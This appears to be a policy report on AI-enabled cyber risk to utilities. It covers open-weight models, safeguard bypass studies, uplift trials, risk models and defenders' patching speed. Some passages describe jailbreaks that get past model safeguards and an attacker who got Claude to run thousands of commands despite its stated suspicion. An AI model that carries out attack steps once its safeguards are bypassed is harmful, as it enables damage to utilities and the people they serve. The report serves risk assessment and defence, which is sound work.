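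It also leaves out many defenders. A town waterworks, unlike a large software company, is not an obvious partner and may never hear that such a programme exists. It can still benefit if a partner finds and fixes flaws in the software it uses.

Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes how Anthropic automatically screens requests from customers with access for signs of hacking and can close their accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts in one year, so the screening catches some people, but that figure does not measure how many it misses or how many banned users came back under other names. An identity check would not have stopped the French-speaking activist, who used other people's stolen keys.

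A developer can also change the rules after release. According to Martin, Anthropic announced on 8 December that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Moonshot cannot make such a change to copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

All of these controls depend on keeping the weights secret. A thief who copied them could run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer could not undo the loss. The Russian-speaking criminals who went after an unreleased Claude model failed, which is some reassurance about ordinary criminals but little about a government's intelligence service, which could try for years and might have help from an employee. A government that stole a model might still not share it with a group it supports, because the group might leak it or attack the wrong people.

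### The US export order

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

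Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. It reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and no American order could withdraw it. GLM-5.2 was well behind the two models that Anthropic had switched off, so the order did keep more capable models from attackers for a few weeks. But those models had safeguards, and the order affected defenders abroad as much as attackers. Rules for American companies can lengthen the lead time only if Chinese companies do not publish equally capable models.

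The White House's voluntary framework for checking models covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, whom the same article cites.

### How well safeguards hold

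The safeguards on closed models are imperfect. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to bypass them in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each worked for many kinds of request. The Monterrey attacker got Claude to carry out thousands of commands after its replies had expressed suspicion. A developer that learns of such a weakness can fix it for all users at once, so an attacker cannot rely on the same method for long.

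Anyone who has the weights of an open model can remove its safeguards by retraining it, though many models refuse so little that an attacker would hardly need to. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the test.

Z.ai did more to safeguard GLM-5.3, adding screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks, according to a news agency report by Baptista and Chen (2026). Screening and monitoring protect only the service that Z.ai itself runs. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the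 attacks and was testing its own product, so an independent test might produce worse results for Claude. The GLM-5.3 finding matters less than it seems, because an attacker who runs the model outside Z.ai's service can remove the remaining safeguards.

A non-state group that chooses an open-weight model therefore avoids the safeguards and the developer's scrutiny, but the model is weaker and takes some technical work to set up. A careful group would probably accept a model that is half a year behind.

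### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release point to benefits that closed models cannot offer. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to anyone. A utility, for example, could check its network plans and controller programs for weaknesses without giving a foreign company a description of its plant. Organisations can also adapt the model to their own equipment, and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model. AISI, which warns about the risks, says some of its own safety research requires access to the weights.

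The June order made the argument about foreign suppliers much stronger. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI company keep open-weight models in case they lose access to American ones. They warn that political decisions could disrupt this backup too, and the best open-weight models now come from China. A copy a utility has already downloaded will keep working whatever either government decides, but the utility might not be able to get a better one later.

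Z.ai argues that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too. One good example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's models broke into it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, which has little to do with hacking.

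The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them afterward. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can restrict it the same day. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI also doubts that attackers and defenders benefit equally. He says a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. The same is true of a plant that has to schedule an outage before installing a patch.

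Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks that a defence which stops one attack can then stop millions. This is more convincing for a technology company with its own engineers than for a utility with one person looking after the computers. The hospital comparison seems to fit most utilities better, at least until they can buy a defence that they can run without an expert.

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips needed to run them. Dario Amodei, who favours caution, runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. According to Semafor, Amodei has suggested testing all powerful models for safety, whether open or closed. Such tests could stop or delay a dangerous release, but they come too late for models already published. Even if no company released another open-weight model, groups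 would keep the ability they gained from Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and could improve on it with better tools and more computing power.

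## Estimates of the risk: trials with people, models and forecasts

We cannot predict what a group would achieve with a capable model just from knowing that it can download one. Tests mostly score agents that researchers have set up, and reports of real attacks seldom show what the attackers could have done without AI. Some researchers have tried to fill this gap by running trials with volunteers, and others have built mathematical models of the risk. Current and former officials have also said what they expect.

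### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants a model, give others no model, and compare the results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative trial on hacking so far. RAND, an American research organisation, ran it for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical skills, to work with or without AI. Those with AI used models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots. Participants had up to eight hours to work through three simulated attacks from start to finish.

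AI made little measurable difference in the trial. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates of AI's effect were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

The trial is only weak evidence that the chatbots of 2025 gave novices no help, because it was probably too small to reliably detect an 18-point gain. Researchers would need roughly 70 to 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, if between 10% and 50% of those without AI succeeded. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each half of the trial, and only some of them were novices.

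AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation or both, which kept them going. If that is right, AI might increase the number of people who attempt an attack more than it improves each attempt. Refusals also hindered the participants with AI, half of whom met at least one. Of those, 40% had to ask again three or more times.

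RAND then repeated the challenges with newer models and no participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions that contained no useful hacking knowledge. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set for less than $20. A person stepped in only when a program froze.

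This result changes the assessment of the risk much more than the trial does. With almost no help, an agent could complete tasks that technically trained people using chatbots had failed at a few months earlier. The open-weight GLM-5.2 later matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking exercises, so a group could probably now get similar results without a commercial account.

Still, no novice took part in the second study. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, which is plausible for these challenges but less certain for a real target, where someone has to choose what to attack and notice when the agent is wrong. Nobody was defending the targets in the study, either. One model also saved time by using progress that another had left behind on a target. A real attacker might benefit in the same way from a system that its owner had only partly cleaned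 up, but this reuse makes the scores a little harder to interpret.

The evidence is mixed on who gains most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. RAND saw signs of the opposite. But the contest teams were not assigned at random, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in skill or enthusiasm. Experience may also help more with directing an agent than with asking a chatbot questions.

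The remaining trials are of little help in estimating the risk. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one beginner, who used an agent over almost a year, with 29 people who had entered the same competition earlier. With only one person, it is impossible to tell how much the agent contributed and how much came from a year of practice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) studied 58 people on defensive tasks. They raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions when a model helped them, so AI can also help inexperienced defenders.

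A good trial would randomly assign people to work with or without current agents. The control group should have search engines and existing hacking tools, because an attacker without AI would have those. The trial would also need a defending team, since Sperisen and colleagues found that undefended exercises had become too easy to be informative. To learn about utilities, researchers would have to add industrial equipment and people who know how to run it.

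A trial in biology offers a model for trials in hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices. The researchers registered their plan in advance and did not know which participants had AI while they worked. Of the participants with an AI model, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, although models do well on written biology tests. The gap between a model's test score and what people achieve with its help is probably smaller in hacking, because an agent can carry out the steps itself, while a person has to do the laboratory work.

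Even an excellent trial would leave out many of the conditions of a real attack. Volunteers do not fear arrest, are not committed to a cause, and cannot spend months on one target.

### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

AI companies mostly manage these risks with "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability in tests, the company adds certain protections. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the protections reduce it. Their report, led by SaferAI, estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack as a product of four quantities:

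expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first used past incidents and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world without useful AI. To estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, they divided it into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it. They estimated the probability of completing each step given that the attacker had completed the previous one, and multiplied these probabilities together.

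They then worked out how each quantity would vary with a model's benchmark score. They ranked tasks from two hacking benchmarks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate the number of attackers, or their chance of getting in, if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers and revised them. A computer drew values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

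Estimating risk this way takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the role of five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

In the scenario that both had assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's.

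In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two it appeared to reduce the damage, partly because Claude predicted that the tools would hinder the attackers and partly because its ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates. The reduction due to narrower ranges results from a flaw in the method. Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

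Two scenarios concern attacks on infrastructure, one on a small facility and one on a large one, but they reveal little about terrorists or hacktivists because both assume attackers at the fourth of five levels of ability. The fifth level covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SaferAI left out attacks on infrastructure by hobbyists, who are generally unable to carry them out. That was reasonable for 2025, but the main question about independent groups is whether AI gives them that ability.

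The method is also hard to apply to that question because it measures how many times larger AI makes an existing risk. If no beginner has ever attacked a certain kind of plant, the starting figure is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to estimate the new number of attackers directly, with no record to work from.

The risk models also assume that determined attackers can get round safeguards and that defences will not improve. These assumptions make the estimates too high if safeguards work or defences get better. But Claude's low estimates for large infrastructure may understate the risk, because it based them partly on the claim that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, which is no longer true.

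Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, estimated what attacks require of attackers rather than the losses they cause. They chose seven common types of attack from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Using incident records and interviews with experts, they identified the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. They then tested a model on 50 unpublished exercises related to those stages.

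Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. If AI makes a typical set of attacks much cheaper, more people can afford them. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of the 50 exercises, a score that is now outdated. Their reasoning is still useful, because it explains why a high score on a stage of an attack that was already cheap should worry defenders less than a modest score on an expensive one. But the result measures only cost, and someone would still have to estimate how many more attacks a lower cost would bring. None of the seven types of attack is specific to industrial equipment.

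### A worked example

These models multiply the probabilities of each step in an attack, so their results depend heavily on the values assumed. As an invented example, suppose a group has a 5% chance of deciding to attack a utility in a given year. If it tries, it has a 20% chance of getting into the network. Once in, it has a 10% chance of gaining useful control of the equipment, and then a 10% chance of keeping up the disruption long enough to cause serious harm. The chance of serious harm that year is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

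Now suppose that AI removes one barrier completely, so that the group always gets into the network. The risk rises fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. Further improvement in the models' ability to break into networks cannot raise it more, because the other three barriers remain.

That conclusion depends on AI affecting only one barrier. The same agent might also help attackers control the equipment, and more groups might try if an attack looks easier. If the chance of trying rose to 10%, the chance of getting in to 60% and the chance of gaining control to 30%, the risk would be 18 times the original figure, even though every barrier would remain.

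Barriers can also be linked because the same plants are weak in several ways. A waterworks with a factory-set password is also less likely to monitor its network. Suppose that one plant in five is weak, and that the three stages of an attack have chances of success of 80%, 40% and 40% at weak plants and 5%, 2.5% and 2.5% at the rest. The averages are still 20%, 10% and 10%, but the risk is almost 13 times as high as before, at about 1 in 780, and nearly all of it comes from the weak plants. A group that could recognise those plants and attack only them would have a 1 in 156 chance of succeeding each year.

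The link may sometimes be reversed, because an old plant with an exposed controller may be simple enough for its staff to run by hand, as at Muleshoe.

The risk increases most when each attempt takes little effort or money, because a group can then make many attempts. In the original example, a single attempt has a 0.2% chance of causing serious harm. If the group attacks 100 different plants, the chance that at least one attempt causes serious harm is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 1,000 plants, it is about 86%.

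| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Yearly chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Original example, one attempt | 0.01% |
| AI removes one barrier | 0.05% |
| Weak plants are weak at every stage | 0.13% |
| AI weakens three barriers at once | 0.18% |
| Attempts on 100 plants | 0.9% |
| Attempts on 1,000 plants | 4.3% |

Even the last figure cannot exceed 5%, the chance that the group tries. It is also correct only if the attempts are independent. If one plant in 500 is vulnerable to the attack and the others are not, a thousand attempts on the same plant are no more likely to succeed than one.

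Each attempt also gives the police another chance to catch the group. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of arrest, the group would succeed before being caught only about one time in six, however many attempts it planned. Fear of arrest could then limit the risk even when computing costs almost nothing.

Small errors also multiply. If each of the four original numbers were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 81. This kind of estimate is better for finding which assumptions matter than for deciding whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

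### Blackouts and worms

Two studies by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, show how much the barriers to an attack can differ. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Multiplying the number of people affected by the hours without power gives a similar ratio, about 12,000, in a comparison with the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

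GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout and found no single technical problem that, if solved, would make it possible. Attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, so better exploits alone would not be enough. GovAI also thinks an AI that could give unskilled groups this capacity would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. It considers an attack causing $10 billion of damage noticeably easier to carry out, and a more useful threshold for deciding when to act.

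A computer worm is malware that spreads by itself. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. It identifies the main bottleneck as developing an exploit that targets widely used software, works without any action by the victim, and gives the attacker extensive control. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, GovAI thinks the additional damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

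In a pilot survey, GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to suppose that this capability was widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and the respondents disagreed about which safeguards would help.

A worm is the more worrying of the two possibilities if the attackers lack industrial knowledge, because it could reach a utility's office computers without anyone targeting the utility. Its makers would have little control over where it spread. That would deter a group that needs to spare its own side, but not one that wants any disruption it can cause.

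### What officials expect

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC warned of an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports the agency's detailed forecast, which is narrower than the headlines: a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware is "highly likely" by 2028. British intelligence assessments normally use that phrase for a probability of about 80–90%.

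This forecast is likely to come true, but that would not have to involve long power cuts, because an attack could fulfil it without stopping any service. Britain counts health, food and government among its critical sectors, so criminals could fulfil the forecast by encrypting a hospital's office files with malware that a model had helped to run or write. Criminals already use models to develop malware, and serious incidents are common. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

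Richard Horne, the agency's head, based the warning mainly on long-tolerated flaws, which he said people could now use AI to find and exploit on a huge scale. He said AI had not created new ways to attack. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that he had made a similar prediction in June about known flaws in old technology. O'Sullivan adds that the agency expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up familiar techniques, not to have autonomous systems run whole attacks.

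That last expectation may already be too cautious. The agency's annual review covers the year to August, before AISI published the Astra results. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports the agency's view that AI is more likely to scale up existing tactics than to find new flaws, but also reports that AI helped discover two critical flaws in software behind about 70% of the world's websites. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says recent progress is changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

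The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, also became dated quickly. Published in February, it found that AI could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish without people, according to TechInformed's summary. Two months later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network by itself. The finding may still hold for defended networks that an agent has to enter from outside, but few researchers have tested agents on such networks.

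For *The Big One*, Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Several named water and electricity as weak points, but they expected different events. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or five, and suggested Russia as the attacker, which he considered more desperate than China. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, was more concerned about an accident in which a government that had already broken into essential systems lost control of an AI agent and caused an outage.

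Kevin Mandia, the founder of a security company, expected an attack on one industry or a few specific targets, because using the best weapons on everything would waste them. These people are experienced, but they were describing scenarios that worried them, and all except Hayden offered little that anyone could later check.

### States or independent groups

The officials who expect states to be responsible point to what states have already done. The Straits Times quotes Horne as saying that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's infrastructure and is best positioned to do so. Axios notes that hackers linked to the Chinese government are already known to have entered American infrastructure. Britain and European governments blame Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. According to ABC News, that attack could have cut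 off power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded.

The main counterargument is deterrence. Nakasone said the United States would respond to an attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. GovAI similarly concludes that the leading states may already be able to cause an enormous blackout but are unlikely to do so outside a war. If so, better AI changes the risk from those states only a little, because they are not held back by a lack of ability.

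The case for worrying about independent groups rests more on their access to AI tools. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, told Axios that nobody can control who gets these tools, which he thought would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, said it was already theoretically possible to ask a model to identify vulnerable hospitals and then try to take them offline. Neither said that a particular terrorist group was planning this. Panetta is probably right about access, because open-weight models soon follow closed ones. But paralysing a country would take coordination, which GovAI found to be the real obstacle.

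Among non-state attackers, the case for concern is strongest for criminals. Ransomware is mostly a criminal business, so the NCSC's main forecast is largely about criminals, even though Horne's speech focused on states. Criminals have the motive and the income, and they can choose the weakest victims. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly says the risk depends on access to the best tools, computing power and economic incentives, and suggests that the costs may favour attackers.

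The disagreement about terrorists is mostly over their intent, which neither benchmarks nor uplift trials measure. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. If that is right, jihadists will mostly keep to knives and bombs. But people who never considered an attack when it required a team and months of work may consider it once AI makes it easier. None of these officials has published a probability that an independent group will cause a long outage.

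## How fast utilities and companies can defend themselves

Open-weight models have matched the hacking ability of the best closed models after four to seven months. Defenders with early access to a closed model can use that time to fix their weaknesses before attackers can run a similar model in private. A browser maker can release hundreds of fixes in four months, but a waterworks that has to schedule an outage before changing anything may not finish a single fix in that time.

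### Slower repairs, faster attacks

The more than 13,000 organisations in the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach report took a median of 43 days to patch a known flaw completely, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. In 2025 they completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, down from 38%. Organisations have the most reason to fix those flaws quickly, so their record on other flaws is probably worse.

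Much of the delay comes from the number of flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, sells software for managing the repair of flaws and supplied more than a billion repair records for the Verizon study. The backlog has probably grown since. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 8,539 new high- or critical-severity flaws between April and June 2026, twice as many as in the same months of 2025. Richard Horne of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

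Attackers have become quicker to exploit published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of the flaws, the first attack came on or before the day of publication, a slightly smaller share than the year before.

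Half of all repairs take longer than the median of 43 days, and many attacks come sooner than the typical 80 days, so a flaw can be attacked before it is fixed. Attackers also keep using a flaw for years against anyone who has not fixed it. CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days, which few organisations seem able to do.

The sharp rise in published flaws has not yet led to a similar rise in attacks. Garrity found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in six months, while the number that attackers used rose by only 10%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in earlier periods. They may already have as many usable flaws as they need. The attacks may also still be to come, since evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw is published.

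### Whether four to seven months is enough

Researchers who find a software flaw conventionally give the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If the developer takes all 90 days and a customer then takes the median 43 days to install the patch, the process takes 133 days, or nearly four and a half months, which is close to the shortest estimate of the lead time. Anthropic reports that maintainers of open-source software have taken an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If customers still took 43 days to install the patch, the process would then take 57 days.

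A single flaw can therefore be found and repaired in time, but there are thousands of flaws and the same few people have to check them all. By November, seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had reported only about 13% of the possible flaws its models had found in open-source software. The 90-day period had not yet started for the rest.

### A software company, a mid-sized firm and a waterworks

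Large software companies can look for flaws in their own code, write the fixes and send them to customers automatically. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Businesses that used an Anthropic tool to scan their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these businesses were that fast because they did not have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

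A mid-sized manufacturer or retailer buys most of its software, so it has to wait for its suppliers to release updates. A small IT team then tests and installs them alongside its other work. But the firm can usually restart an office server overnight, and it can often afford an outside company to watch its network. Such a firm would benefit more from better information about which flaws matter than from learning about more flaws.

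Most US water systems have none of these advantages. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, a 2026 CyberScoop opinion article by three security specialists, says that some 45,000 systems each serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that many of them lack the money, staff and expertise to protect themselves. About 4,500 more are medium-sized and about 450 are large. The article also repeats a claim from a senator's press release that about 80% of water systems lack basic protections.

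Money alone would not let a waterworks patch its software as fast as an office can, because a faulty update could interrupt the water supply. If a town has two pumps and one is under repair, the operator may reasonably decide not to patch the other.

### What early access has achieved

Project Glasswing has helped Anthropic and its partners find flaws, but it has done less to get them fixed. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

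Outsiders have had trouble checking even the modest totals. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public list when the company's dashboard showed 421. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Exaggerated ratings waste the time of the people who decide what to fix first.

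By July attackers had used just one of the 126 Glasswing flaws that had received a public identifier. That could mean defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that attackers had little interest in them. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because attackers use only about 1.4% of all published flaws.

Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 and that other companies would build the model into their security products. Users of those products receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes misuse harder. This suits a utility better than direct access would, because its staff don't need to know how to direct a model.

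The British government's trial produced clearer results on a smaller scale. Over a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly and used several models to search the government's published code for weaknesses. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

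The £32 leaves out staff time, which was probably the larger cost, because people had to check the important findings. Some of the 407 findings were already known, and other protections covered them. The teams also found that which leading model they used mattered less than how they divided the work, which is encouraging for defenders who cannot get the best model. A second phase will include code that is not public. Neither phase matches conditions at a waterworks, where a supplier owns much of the software and the utility may never see the code.

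### Why defenders automate less than attackers

Cyber Shield is a more ambitious British programme to build agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). The NCSC intends these agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but it has not yet reported results.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, has explained why progress may be slow. An attacker's agent can tell at once whether an exploit has worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often has no clear sign of success, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. If it installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong traffic, it can cause the outage the owner feared. Someone must therefore approve each risky action and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin,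 2026) reports that Chismon thinks making such actions safe enough to automate is still an unsolved problem.

His argument applies especially to a plant, where a mistaken command can move equipment. It applies much less to tasks that change nothing, such as summarising reports of new threats or sorting alarms, and Chismon recommends starting with those. Even an agent that only alerts the right person at night could make a large difference to a utility with nobody on duty.

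### Aid to American utilities

After the July attacks on water systems, several organisations offered free or subsidised help to US utilities. The largest public effort is Project Watershed 250, which the White House launched in Texas on 31 August. A dozen technology and security companies described their contributions at the launch (Starks, 2026, *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*). *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* (Texas Cyber Command, 2026) mentions more than 7,400 public water systems in the state but not how many are taking part. The results will help the government decide whether to expand the programme nationally, according to *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

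In October, Dragos, the consultancy Accenture and the training organisation SANS Institute announced a foundation for utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue. About 97% of US utilities are below that limit, according to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026).

Anthropic's programme, also from October, works through companies that already protect infrastructure. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how the companies will install fixes without disrupting service.

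| Programme | Who pays | Reach | What utilities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 | Companies volunteer their help | Texas water utilities, for six months | Security assessments, simulated attacks and help with repairs |
| Accenture, Dragos and SANS foundation | The three founders, $10 million in total | Up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities | Monitoring software, hardware, installation and training |
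| Anthropic's infrastructure programme | Not specified | Customers of 11 founding partners | Help from security companies that have Anthropic's models and engineers |

The foundation's help is the most concrete, and it has no time limit. Its budget comes to about $20,000 per utility. But even if all 500 places went to small waterworks, they would cover only about 1% of the 45,000. Dragos sells the monitoring software it is giving away, so it may gain paying customers later, but the software is just as useful to a town that could not have bought it.

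The National Rural Water Association has arranged for five security companies to share information about threats and patches, and Anthropic says it has offered its models and technical support to more than half of US states. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes the company admitting that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". Nobody has yet published evidence that any of these programmes has made a utility safer.

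### Whether AI favours defence in the long run

One reason for optimism is that a program's owner can search the source code for flaws before release, with as much computing as the budget allows, while an attacker has to wait for the finished product. Each version contains a finite number of flaws, so if models become good enough to find nearly every serious one, attackers who search later will find little. Anthropic expects developers to eventually catch bugs this way before customers receive the software. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, similarly argues that stronger systems, better detection and automated response could preserve a "defender advantage".

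Mozilla's experience with Firefox gives the argument some support, but new features keep adding flaws, and a better model may find problems that an earlier one missed. The best test would be to scan the same product repeatedly with successively stronger models. If each scan still found fewer serious flaws than the last, the supply of serious flaws would be running out.

The argument fails for equipment that nobody can patch. An old controller whose maker has stopped issuing updates also has a finite number of flaws, but finding them does not remove them. Attackers can also learn where to look in the old controller from every published fix for a similar, newer product. Finding many more flaws protects Firefox users, who receive updates automatically, but it could leave a plant with 15-year-old equipment more exposed than before.

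Both arguments also concern software flaws, which many attacks on utilities have not needed. Anyone who can reach a controller that still has its factory-set password can log in to it. The owner can change the password in minutes at no cost, if somebody knows the controller is there.

Within a few years, AI may well help defenders more than attackers at large software companies, but help attackers more at small utilities for as long as they use their old equipment. Better defences at the large companies would also help the utilities, whose office computers run those companies' products. But they could also lead attackers to look for easier victims, including small utilities.

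### Protection without patches

Several measures work even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The simplest is to disconnect controllers from the internet. An attacker then has to get into the utility's own network first or go to the site, which rules out the crude lock-outs that need the least skill. US agencies recommended disconnecting controllers to waterworks after the July attacks. This burdens the utilities least able to take on extra work, because an operator who looks after several pumping stations from a laptop would have to drive to them. A utility that cannot give up remote access can put it behind a separate, well-protected login, so that nobody on the internet can reach the controller directly.

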